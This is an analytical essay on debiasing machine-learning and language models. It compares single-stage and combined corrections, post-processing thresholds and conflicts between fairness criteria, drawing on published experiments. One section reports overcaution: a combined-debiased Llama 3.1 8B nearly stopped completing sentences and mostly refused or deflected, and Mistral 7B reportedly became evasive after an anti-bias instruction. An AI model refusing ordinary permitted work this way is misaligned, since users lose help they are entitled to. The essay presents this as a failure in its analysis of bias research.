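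Claims that a fix works often depend even more on weak tests, because a model can reach a good score in many ways without becoming fairer. It can lose language ability, as BiasEdit's models did, or become evasive, as Mistral 7B did after an anti-bias instruction. It can also just satisfy the judge that guided its correction, as in Raheem's experiments. Meade and colleagues warn that stereotype tests can show that a model is biased but not that it is unbiased. If the test items are faulty, even a high bias score is uncertain evidence of bias.

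The hiring results of Karvonen and Marks are stronger because they measure interview decisions directly. A loss of language ability or a badly written stereotype would not by itself make those decisions equal, although a model that accepted everyone would also show no gap between groups. Equal treatment is clearly the right target in that task. The same edit might do harm in a legal assistant that needs to know when the law treats groups differently, and neither the hiring test nor the covert-bias tests would detect that harm.

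## Do combined stages do better than one?

Even an imperfect test can show whether a combination does better than each of its corrections alone, as long as researchers use the same test for all of them. Guo and colleagues recommend combining all three stages, and *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* advises debiasing throughout a model's life. Experiments partly support this advice. Two corrections often do better than one, but a third usually adds little, and some combinations do worse than one of their corrections alone.

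### The arguments for combining

Different stages suit different sources of bias. Learning bias comes from the objective and other modelling choices, and in the hate-speech research that Fillies and colleagues surveyed, all the methods aimed at it change the training. Most of the methods aimed at low group coverage change the data. A developer with both problems may therefore need both kinds of method. But the survey also lists adversarial training as a method against three sources of bias, so a single method can sometimes address several.

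Another argument for combining stages is that later training can bring bias back. Ordinary later training may add little bias, judging by the results of Yahia and colleagues, but fine-tuning on skewed records is a greater risk. Tokpo and colleagues got their smallest gender gaps by using swapped text in both pretraining and fine-tuning. This supports correcting a model more than once, but not necessarily in different ways, since both steps changed the data.

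People also argue that a second correction catches what the first one misses. This assumes that the two corrections don't miss the same biases.

### When two layers share a blind spot

Suppose a model would give 100 biased answers, and each of two corrections prevents 80 of them when used alone. The result of using both is

share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

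If the two corrections' failures are unrelated, the second misses 20% of the 20 answers the first missed, leaving 4. But if the same answers are hard for both, the second might miss 80% of those 20, leaving 16.

Methods at different stages often fail on the same cases because they use the same materials. A developer might swap "he" and "she" in the training text and later project out the direction between "he" and "she". Both steps start from the same word pairs, so both may have little effect on what the model infers from the name "Emily".

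Labels can cause the same problem. The detoxification methods that Xu, Pathak and colleagues tested acted at two stages, but all relied on the same kind of faulty toxicity labels, so combining them would have repeated the error.

One correction can also undo another. In an example from Fillies and colleagues, a developer adds gender-swapped copies of sentences and then replaces every gendered word with a neutral placeholder. "The woman was rude" and its copy, "The man was rude", become identical, so the only effect of the swap is that the model trains on the same sentence twice.

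### Sixty versions of one classifier

The most extensive of these experiments used tables of data instead of text. Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022), in *Cascaded Debiasing*, tested nine correction methods: two that change the data, four that change the training and three that change the predictions. They tried each method alone and in all 50 combinations that use at most one method per stage. Including an uncorrected version, they compared 60 versions on each of four datasets, predicting a person's income, credit risk, likelihood of reoffending or response to a bank's marketing. Every version used logistic regression, which bases its prediction on a weighted sum of facts about the person.

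Combining corrections made the groups' results more equal, but most gaps were still larger than one percentage point (0.01). The share of group measures with a smaller gap rose steadily from 2% with no correction to 12% with three.

Ghai and colleagues also compared the average results for one, two and three corrections, using nine fairness measures on each dataset. One correction was fairer than two in 44% of these 36 comparisons, and three were fairer than two in half. They point out that these figures show how often one number of corrections was fairer than another, not by how much, so a third correction could still have narrowed some gaps considerably. However, three corrections gave worse predictions than two in six of eight comparisons (75%), which used only two performance measures per dataset.

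One of those measures was the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the people in the positive class and includes few others. With three corrections, the average F1 score fell from 69% to 61% for the advantaged groups and from 63% to 49% for the disadvantaged ones, so the gap grew from 6 points to 12. Unfair labels may explain some of the new "errors", but fewer in the income data, where the labels record what people earned rather than someone's opinion of them.

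The gap between groups can narrow without anyone being better off. On the income data, 13 of the methods and combinations narrowed the gender gap in the false negative rate, the share of high earners whom the classifier wrongly labelled as low earners. In 10 of those cases, the rate rose for men, women or both.

The choice of methods also mattered more than their number. One combination altered the data, trained the classifier against an "auditor" that looks for unfairly treated subgroups, then changed borderline predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group. It ranked in the top ten for more measures than any other version. When the researchers replaced only the last step with one that equalises error rates, the new combination ranked in the bottom ten more often than any other.

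The new combination still ranked first of the 60 versions for equal rates of positive predictions and for equal false negative rates, but 56th for accuracy and last for treating similar people alike. A company that cared only about the first two measures might have chosen it.

Ghai and colleagues are encouraged that combinations dominate the top of their rankings, where a combination came first on seven of the eight fairness measures they list. But 50 of the 60 versions were combinations, so even random rankings would put a combination first on six or seven of the eight.

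### One stage doing most of the work

In *End-To-End Bias Mitigation*, Feldman and Peake (2021) also used the income data, but with a small neural network. They tested one method per stage, in every combination, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Their data method moves men's and women's figures towards a common distribution, their training method is adversarial debiasing, and their output method adjusts predictions to equalise a chosen error rate. In the table, a change of sign means the gap now favours the other gender.

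| Stages corrected | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions (points) | Gap in true positive rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | −19.4 | −28.8 |
| Data | 83.1% | −20.6 | −30.4 |
| Training | 81.2% | −2.2 | 10.4 |
| Output | 77.8% | −0.6 | 15.3 |
| Data and training | 81.3% | −2.9 | 8.9 |
| Data and output | 77.8% | −0.6 | 15.5 |
| Training and output | 81.1% | −2.7 | 7.9 |
| All three | 81.1% | −3.0 | 7.9 |

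Feldman and Peake conclude that combining methods makes the model fairer at similar accuracy. They count a gap as fair if it is no more than 10 points in either direction. The combination of all three methods met that limit on every measure, and no single method did. But adversarial training alone missed it by less than half a point and accounted for most of the improvement.

Adding the output method to adversarial training narrowed the gap in true positive rates by another 2.5 points. Adding the data method to those two narrowed it by only 0.05 points and slightly widened the gap in positive predictions. The data method had also made the model less fair when used alone. On this dataset, the results support combining adversarial training with the output method, but they give almost no reason to add the data method.

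### Stacked corrections for abusive language

Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tested combinations of three corrections on text classifiers. The classifiers learned to detect sexism from 18,000 tweets, but also learned to treat harmless sentences such as "You are a good woman" as sexist. The researchers used word vectors with the gender direction projected out, added gender-swapped copies of the tweets, and trained the classifiers on a larger, less biased set of 60,000 tweets before the original ones.

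They tested the classifiers on 576 pairs of artificial sentences that differed only in a gendered word. The gap score adds up how far the error rates for men and for women are from the overall rate, so 0 is ideal. Each cell gives the gap for missed abusive sentences, then the gap for harmless sentences flagged as abusive. The three classifiers are types of small neural network common before transformers.

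| Corrections | CNN | GRU | GRU with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.305 / 0.263 | 0.301 / 0.254 | 0.315 / 0.306 |
| Projected vectors | 0.333 / 0.337 | 0.274 / 0.270 | 0.291 / 0.330 |
| Swapped copies | 0.164 / 0.104 | 0.044 / 0.040 | 0.114 / 0.098 |
| Extra tweets | 0.302 / 0.240 | 0.241 / 0.181 | 0.310 / 0.212 |
| Projected vectors and swapped copies | 0.157 / 0.096 | 0.006 / 0.027 | 0.067 / 0.059 |
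| Swapped copies and extra tweets | 0.163 / 0.122 | 0.141 / 0.095 | 0.185 / 0.065 |
| All three | 0.135 / 0.095 | 0.081 / 0.059 | 0.055 / 0.030 |

Two corrections on the plain GRU gave the best result, cutting its gaps by 98% and 89%. Adding the extra tweets made that classifier less fair than it was with swapped copies alone. The other two classifiers had their smallest gaps with all three corrections, although the third correction made little difference for the CNN. Fillies and colleagues cite this study as finding that all three methods together work best, which is true for two of the classifiers, but the best overall result used only two methods.

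The table also allows a rough check of whether the corrections work independently. If they did, each would leave the same share of the gap whether or not the other was in use. For missed abuse in the plain GRU, projection alone left 91% of the gap and swapping alone left 15%, so together they should have left about 13%, but they left 2%. This pair did better than independence would predict for both gaps in all three classifiers. Swapping combined with the extra tweets did no better than independence would predict in five of the six cases, and in the plain GRU it did much worse. The results for each correction alone were therefore not enough to predict how the pairs would perform.

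The plain GRU's near-zero gaps are less impressive because the classifier was poor at telling abusive sentences from harmless ones. With two corrections, it scored a random abusive sentence above a random harmless one only 66.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With all three, the figure was 85.4%. A classifier that makes many mistakes about both genders can still have a small gap, so the version with three corrections could be more useful despite its larger gaps.

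These corrections also don't cover all three stages. Park and colleagues applied them all before the classifier was finished and didn't adjust its decisions afterwards.

### Training and revision in newer models

In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested a combination of pre-processing and post-processing on current language models. They adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, such as imagining someone who contradicts the stereotype. Their training method fine-tunes a model on 500 examples of biased statements followed by a step-by-step correction, plus 100 ordinary examples. This is pre-processing because it changes the training text and keeps the usual objective. Their revision method is post-processing, since the model revises its own answer using one of the techniques.

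They compared these methods with eleven others on five bias tests. For each test, they ranked the methods by how far their scores were from the unbiased value, then averaged each method's ranks. Revision alone and training plus revision took the top two places for all three models. The combination came first for Llama 3.1 8B, while revision alone came first for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 27B.

Ranks don't show how much the extra stage contributes. The next table gives the average reduction in bias, in percentage points, over the six scores that the five tests produce (one test has two parts):

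| Model | Training alone | Revision alone | Both | Effect of adding training to revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 6.6 | 8.3 | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.6 | 5.4 | 4.2 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 | −0.8 |

Revision produced nearly all of the improvement, and a second stage brought no consistent benefit. Adding training improved five of the six scores for the smallest model, but worsened five for Llama 70B and four for Qwen. Most of these differences are small compared with the statistical uncertainty in each score, so they don't show that training does harm.

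The source of the training examples may be part of the reason. Llama 3.3 70B generated the corrections, so the 70B model was training on its own answers and had little new to learn from them, while the 8B model was learning from a much larger one. But this wouldn't explain Qwen's result.

Raj and colleagues describe training plus revision as the most reliable configuration. Their results support this for the 8B model, but for the other two models, revision alone was at least as good and required no training. However, revision roughly doubles the time a model takes to answer.

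### How two sound corrections overcorrect

A combination can fail even if each part works as intended. Suppose that 20% of the engineers in a model's stories are women, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the developer wants half. One team fine-tunes the model to multiply those odds by 4. Another team, working with the original model, designs a decoding rule that also multiplies them by 4. Either change alone would bring the share to half, but together they raise the odds to 4 to 1, so 80% of the engineers are women.

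| Corrections | Odds of a woman | Share of engineers who are women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Fine-tuning | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Decoding rule | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Both | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Although each team's tests would show a perfect result, users would get a model as skewed as the original, but in the opposite direction. The second team could have avoided this by measuring the fine-tuned model first. If fine-tuning had only doubled the odds, to 1 to 2, the decoding rule would have needed to double them again instead of multiplying them by 4.

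The output method that Feldman and Peake used does adapt in this way, because it bases its changes on the errors of the classifier it receives. Adversarial training alone reversed the gap in true positive rates, leaving a gap of 10.4 points in the opposite direction, and the output method alone left a reversed gap of 15.3 points. If their effects had added up, the reversed gap would have been more than 50 points. With both methods together it was 7.9 points, smaller than with either alone.

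Raj and colleagues measured a clear case of overcorrection in free text. They had Llama 3.1 8B complete sentences from HONEST, the test of hurtful completions, and had GPT-5.5 rate 50 answers from each version. Harm runs from 0 to 6 and the other two scores from 0 to 2. These are the results for revision without a worked example in the prompt:

| Version | Harm | Refusing or deflecting | Respectful, specific answers |
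|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.96 | 0.10 | 1.66 |
| Training | 0.76 | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| Revision | 0.76 | 0.34 | 1.24 |
| Both | 0.10 | 1.94 | 0.14 |

The combined version had almost stopped completing the sentences, a failure that would have looked like a great success if the researchers had reported only harm. Training alone didn't make the model more evasive and revision alone did so only slightly, so a developer could not have predicted the effect of using both from either result. In a separate check of the same kind of answer, the steps of the correction procedure appeared in 58% of answers from the combined version, compared with 10% after revision alone and none after training alone. This suggests that the model was often explaining how to avoid a stereotype instead of finishing the sentence.

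Fifty answers and one automatic judge are not much evidence, but the difference is very large. It did not show up in the same study's multiple-choice tests, and the model's accuracy on reasoning questions did not fall. Qwen had a milder overshoot on CrowS-Pairs, where 50 is neutral. Revision moved its score from 63.5 to 47.7, and adding training moved it further from neutral, to 45.3.

Each added correction can also have side effects on groups it doesn't target. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* found that these are common even with a single correction.

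### Advice that goes further than the evidence

These experiments do not fully support the recommendation to correct bias at every stage. The two most systematic studies of all three stages used models that predict outcomes from tabular data, and the abusive-language study used small classifiers from 2018. In the newest study, adding a second stage helped one language model but not the other two. Liang and colleagues' three-stage language-model system arguably contains only two corrections.

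Arzaghi and colleagues use a design better suited to large models. They compare and combine their method for unlearning stereotypes with swapped training data and with self-debiasing of the output. They make no other correction to the model itself, so that the effects are easier to separate.

A thorough test on a chat model would compare the eight versions in Feldman and Peake's table (no correction, each stage alone, each pair, and all three). Researchers would adjust each later correction to the model produced by the earlier ones, and spend as much effort tuning the single corrections as the combinations. They would measure both decisions and free text, since evasive answers can look fair on a multiple-choice test. A company that already uses several corrections can run a smaller test by switching them off one at a time and measuring what changes.

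## When is one stage enough, and what can no stage correct?

In a very large comparison of methods for yes-or-no decisions based on tabular data, a simple correction after training matched or beat every method applied at an earlier stage. This is the best evidence that one well-chosen stage can be enough. It applies to some uses of language models, such as screening, but not to open-ended writing. No stage can correct unfairness that comes from a conflict between two reasonable definitions of fairness or from how people use the system.

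### A different pass mark for each group

Suppose a language model gives every CV a score from 0 to 100, and an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 60. Of the applicants who would do the job well, 80% of the men reach that mark but only 60% of the women. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed leaving the model unchanged and choosing a separate pass mark for each group.

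| Rule | Pass mark, men | Pass mark, women | Suitable men / women who pass | Unsuitable men / women who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass mark | 60 | 60 | 80% / 60% | 20% / 12% |
| Equal opportunity | 60 | 50 | 80% / 80% | 20% / 26% |
| Equalized odds | 60, with one man in ten decided at random | 50 | 80% / 80% | 26% / 26% |

Equal opportunity requires only that suitable people in each group have the same chance of passing, so lowering the women's pass mark to 50 is enough. Equalized odds also requires that unsuitable people in each group have the same chance of passing. In this example the score is less informative about women, so the employer can meet both requirements only by making worse decisions about men. The employer ignores the scores of one man in ten, chosen at random, and passes each of these men with a probability of 80%.

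That last step does not help women. Hardt and colleagues defend it because it makes the employer bear the losses from poor predictions about women, which gives the employer a reason to collect better information about them.

They estimated the costs of such rules using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. A lender using one threshold for everyone would earn 99.3% of the profit it could make without any fairness rule. It would earn 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds, and 69.8% if it lent to the same share of every group.

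### Why correcting last can be nearly optimal

The best possible score would be the true probability of the outcome, given all the information the model has about a person. If an employer had that score, nothing else in the CV would help predict who was suitable. Any fair classifier, however it was trained, would therefore have an equally accurate fair counterpart that used only the score and the person's group.

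Real scores fall short of this ideal. Hardt and colleagues proved that the adjusted classifier is still nearly optimal if the score is close to it:

error after adjustment ≤ error of the best fair classifier + 2√2 × d

Here "fair" means satisfying equalized odds. For each pass mark, group and outcome, the share of people above the mark may differ between the real score and the ideal one. The largest such difference is d. If d is 0.01, the adjusted classifier's error rate is at most 2.8 percentage points higher than that of the best fair classifier.

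This is a strong argument for post-processing, but even the best fair classifier will make many mistakes if the available information predicts the outcome poorly. Hardt and colleagues recommend getting better data first and adjusting thresholds only when that is no longer possible.

### When the model has thrown away what the correction needs

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) constructed cases in which correcting a model only after training fails badly. Suppose half of all applicants are suitable. A person's group matches their suitability 90% of the time, and a test result matches it 80% of the time in both groups. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier ignores the test and passes everyone in group 1, with an error rate of 10%.

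A later correction receives only that classifier's answer and the person's group, which in this example always match. To treat the groups equally, it must ignore both, so it can do no better than random guessing. A classifier trained to be fair from the start would have used the test and been wrong 20% of the time.

The theorem survives this example because it assumes a score. These are the probabilities that an applicant is suitable:

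| | Passed the test | Failed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Group 0 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

A single threshold of 0.5 separates group 1 from group 0. Thresholds of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 instead separate people who passed the test from those who failed, and give the same 20% error rate as fair training. The mistake was to reduce the score to a yes or no before correcting it.

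In another example from Woodworth and colleagues, even having the model's score doesn't help to correct it afterwards. The model is restricted to one piece of information and uses the group instead of the test result, so the score doesn't reflect the test result at all. They conclude that fairness generally has to be part of training. They propose two stages, first training with an approximate fairness constraint and then adjusting the result using data that the training didn't use. But they prove that for linear models and a weaker fairness criterion, correcting afterwards works as well as building fairness into training.

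### Eleven thousand models

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) asked whether such counterexamples arise in real data. They trained 11,000 models across 11 evaluation scenarios, using six datasets with between 49,000 and 2.3 million rows. In ten scenarios, the models used US census surveys to predict income, commuting time, health insurance coverage, moving house or employment, with each of these five tasks run once with four racial groups and once with two. In the eleventh, they predicted how much medical care people would use.

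For each scenario, they trained four ordinary kinds of model, alone and with two pre-processing and three in-processing methods where the software allowed. This gave 20 combinations, and they trained each 50 times with different settings.

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* argues that earlier comparisons treated post-processing unfairly in two ways. Researchers usually required it to equalise error rates exactly but allowed other methods to leave a small gap. They also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could perform better in the comparison just because its model predicted better.

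To solve the first problem, Cruz and Hardt wrote a program that finds the most accurate thresholds for any permitted gap. To solve the second, they introduced "unprocessing", which chooses group thresholds for a fairness-trained model to maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness.

Suppose an ordinary model is 82% accurate with a gap of 30 points, and a model trained with a fairness penalty is 79% accurate with a gap of 5. Neither is clearly better. Unprocessing raises the second model's accuracy to 81%, still below the ordinary model's 82%, so the ordinary model has the better scores. If new thresholds then reduce the ordinary model's gap to 5 points at 80% accuracy, it is one point more accurate than the penalized model with the same gap.

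In each scenario, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models and selected the most accurate one, ignoring fairness. They then adjusted its thresholds for each permitted gap and compared the results with all the original models on new data. At every level of fairness, the adjusted model matched or beat every pre-processing and in-processing method, within the statistical uncertainty. The uncertainty was greatest for the medical data, the smallest dataset.

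The winning model had sometimes already been debiased. In the four-group scenarios, an ordinary model had the most accurate scores for income and health insurance, but the most accurate models for the other three tasks had been trained with a fairness method, two with pre-processing and one with in-processing. These methods improved the predictions, perhaps because some of them use much more computing time, and the thresholds then set the level of fairness. A developer might therefore still want to try training with fairness methods, but should judge them by the accuracy of the resulting scores.

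### What this means for other comparisons

This result weakens any claim that a training method or a combination is best if the researchers didn't compare it with well-chosen thresholds on the most accurate model available. It also casts doubt on Ferrara's view that in-processing usually gives the best balance.

The experiments on combined stages also don't show whether a more accurate model with adjusted thresholds would have beaten the combinations, because Ghai and colleagues used logistic regression throughout and Feldman and Peake used one small neural network.

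Later tests on tabular data mostly agree with Cruz and Hardt. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) found post-processing the most reliable stage when models train on artificial records made to protect privacy. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) combined an in-processing method with a post-processing one, and the results were generally between those of each method alone.

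*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared ten methods, including Cruz and Hardt's thresholds. One test, on health insurance data, required each group's rate of positive predictions to be within 10% of the overall rate, checking sex, age and race separately. The thresholds met this requirement with 77.5% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for an uncorrected model. Only one other method met it, with 49.6% accuracy.

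The thresholds did much worse when the output was a score instead of a decision. They reduced the chance that a random positive case scored above a random negative one from 81.2% to below 70%, while one training penalty didn't lower it. An employer whose recruiters look at the scores themselves might therefore do better to debias the model during training.

Defrance and colleagues also warn that the labels used to measure accuracy may be biased. They trained models on people's guesses about how pupils would do at school, then tested them against both the guesses and the pupils' actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results. The dataset has only 856 pupils, but the same problem could arise in hiring. If past ratings of CVs were unfair to women, choosing the model that best predicts those ratings could mean choosing the most biased one. Checking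 for equal error rates against the same ratings would not reveal the mistake.

Thresholds can also fail because of how a company sets them. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) used a popular software tool to equalise groups' rates of positive predictions. The gap narrowed in 9 of 14 cases where it had been above 20 points, but widened in 3 of 4 where it had been below 5. Four of the five failures with large gaps disappeared when Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. The fifth disappeared when he chose the thresholds on data the model had not trained on.

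A correction can make rates almost equal across groups while raising them sharply for everyone. In Narla's loan data, one model had predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the correction, it predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, up from less than 4%. Part of this rise came from a change in what the tool was maximising, not from the fairness rule.

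### Which uses of language models qualify

Cruz and Hardt didn't test text or images. Yang and Sun (2024) found in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* that pre-processing and in-processing did better than post-processing on images. Unprocessing might change that ranking, but the finding is some reason to doubt that Cruz and Hardt's result for tables carries over to images or text.

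Group thresholds need a score, a known group and an agreed criterion. Equalized odds also needs a correct answer against which to count errors. Language-model tasks differ in how many of these they have:

| Use | Score | Group | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening CVs | Yes, if the service gives probabilities | Often unknown | Known only for people the employer hired |
| Flagging toxic comments | Usually | Often clear for people mentioned, rarely for the writer | Human labels, which may be biased |
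| Writing stories or letters | No | Sometimes clear | None |

Screening and classification are therefore the best candidates for debiasing at a single stage. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) points out that post-processing is also convenient for them, because a company can apply it to a large model it rents as a service. But the optimality theorem gives little reassurance if a chat model's scores are far from the true probabilities.

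Adjusting a decision threshold can't correct bias in open-ended writing, such as a model making every nurse in its stories a woman. The stories have no score to apply a threshold to, and a fictional nurse has no correct gender to measure errors against. Adjusting a threshold also doesn't change the model's associations, so a screening tool with equal error rates could still write colder rejection letters to one group.

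The law may rule out separate pass marks even where they would work. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that used the pass marks of 60 and 50 in the example could be breaking this law. Karvonen and Marks tested an edit to internal representations that narrowed hiring gaps without needing to know each applicant's group, so it may be a more practical single-stage fix for hiring.

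### Fair predictions and fair errors

Even with perfect access to the model and the data, a developer may have to choose between two kinds of fairness, calibration and equalized odds. A score is calibrated if it means the same thing in every group. For example, of the people in each group with a score of 60%, about 60% should turn out to be positive cases. Calibration usually conflicts with equalized odds when the groups have different base rates, or shares of positive cases.

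The dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, made the conflict famous. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

Both could be right, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with this equation:

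false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true positive rate

Here p is the base rate, and precision is the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Suppose a tool rates 1,000 people from each group, identifies 60% of those who will reoffend, and has a precision of 60% in both groups:

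| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Correctly rated high-risk | 306 | 234 |
| Wrongly rated high-risk | 204 | 156 |
| Precision | 306 / 510 = 60% | 234 / 390 = 60% |
| Will not reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| False positive rate | 204 / 490 = 42% | 156 / 610 = 26% |

A high-risk rating means the same thing in both groups, but a Black defendant who won't reoffend is much more likely to receive one than a white defendant who won't. To lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to 26% while still identifying 306 reoffenders, the tool could wrongly flag only about 125 people. Precision would then be 71% for Black defendants and 60% for white ones, so a judge would have reason to interpret a high-risk rating differently depending on the defendant's race.

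Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a calibrated score can have the same average among positive cases in both groups, and the same average among negative cases, only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even approximately meeting all three conditions requires being close to one of those cases. The proof covers any method of producing a score, including human judgment, so no combination of debiasing stages can meet all three conditions outside those cases.

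The conflict applies whenever a language model predicts something about people and the base rates differ between groups, as in lending or hiring. A biased model can still have larger gaps than the base rates make necessary, and debiasing can remove the excess. The recorded base rates may also be wrong. Records of reoffending usually count arrests, so if the police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, that group's recorded base rate will be too high. Adjusting the model can't show how much of the recorded difference is real.

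### What the system is for, and who decides

Statistics can also fail to show whether a score is discriminatory. Hardt and colleagues describe two hypothetical lenders. One combines an applicant's financial record with race, or with a stand-in for it such as the languages spoken at home. The other uses only wealth, which here directly determines who repays but is unevenly distributed by race. The relationships among score, race and repayment are identical in both cases, so any test that uses only these three variables must give both lenders the same result, although the first seems to be racial profiling and the second might not be.

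The effect of a risk score depends on how it is used as well as how accurate it is. Chouldechova points out that some scores lead to harsher penalties, while others help officials decide who should receive support. A false positive means undeserved punishment in the first case and unnecessary help in the second, even if the model and its error rates are the same.

Examples like these support a broader objection to treating bias as a technical fault. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that researchers define the system too narrowly, including the data and the model but not the people and institutions that use them. A tool that works fairly in one court may be unfair in another, and sometimes it is best not to build a tool at all.

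Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) made a related criticism of language research in *Language (Technology) is Power*, which reviewed 146 papers on bias and found that many didn't explain which model behaviour was harmful, to whom and why. For a filter that flags African-American English, they would want researchers to ask who defines offensive speech, as well as whether the error rates match across dialects. If speakers of the dialect have no say in that definition, equalising the error rates applies someone else's standard more evenly.

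Some researchers who build and test corrections accept much of this. Cruz and Hardt say their work doesn't address whether anyone should equalise error rates. Defrance and colleagues call their view of fairness highly technical and inherently limited, but still think it can have practical value.

That defence is sound but limited. In the hiring example, lowering the women's pass mark gives 20 more of every 100 suitable women an interview, and they benefit even if nobody has settled what fairness means. Measuring error rates by group also gives people outside the company specific figures to challenge. The danger is that a company will present a smaller gap as proof that its tool is fair, when the people being assessed may object to the criterion or to any use of the tool.
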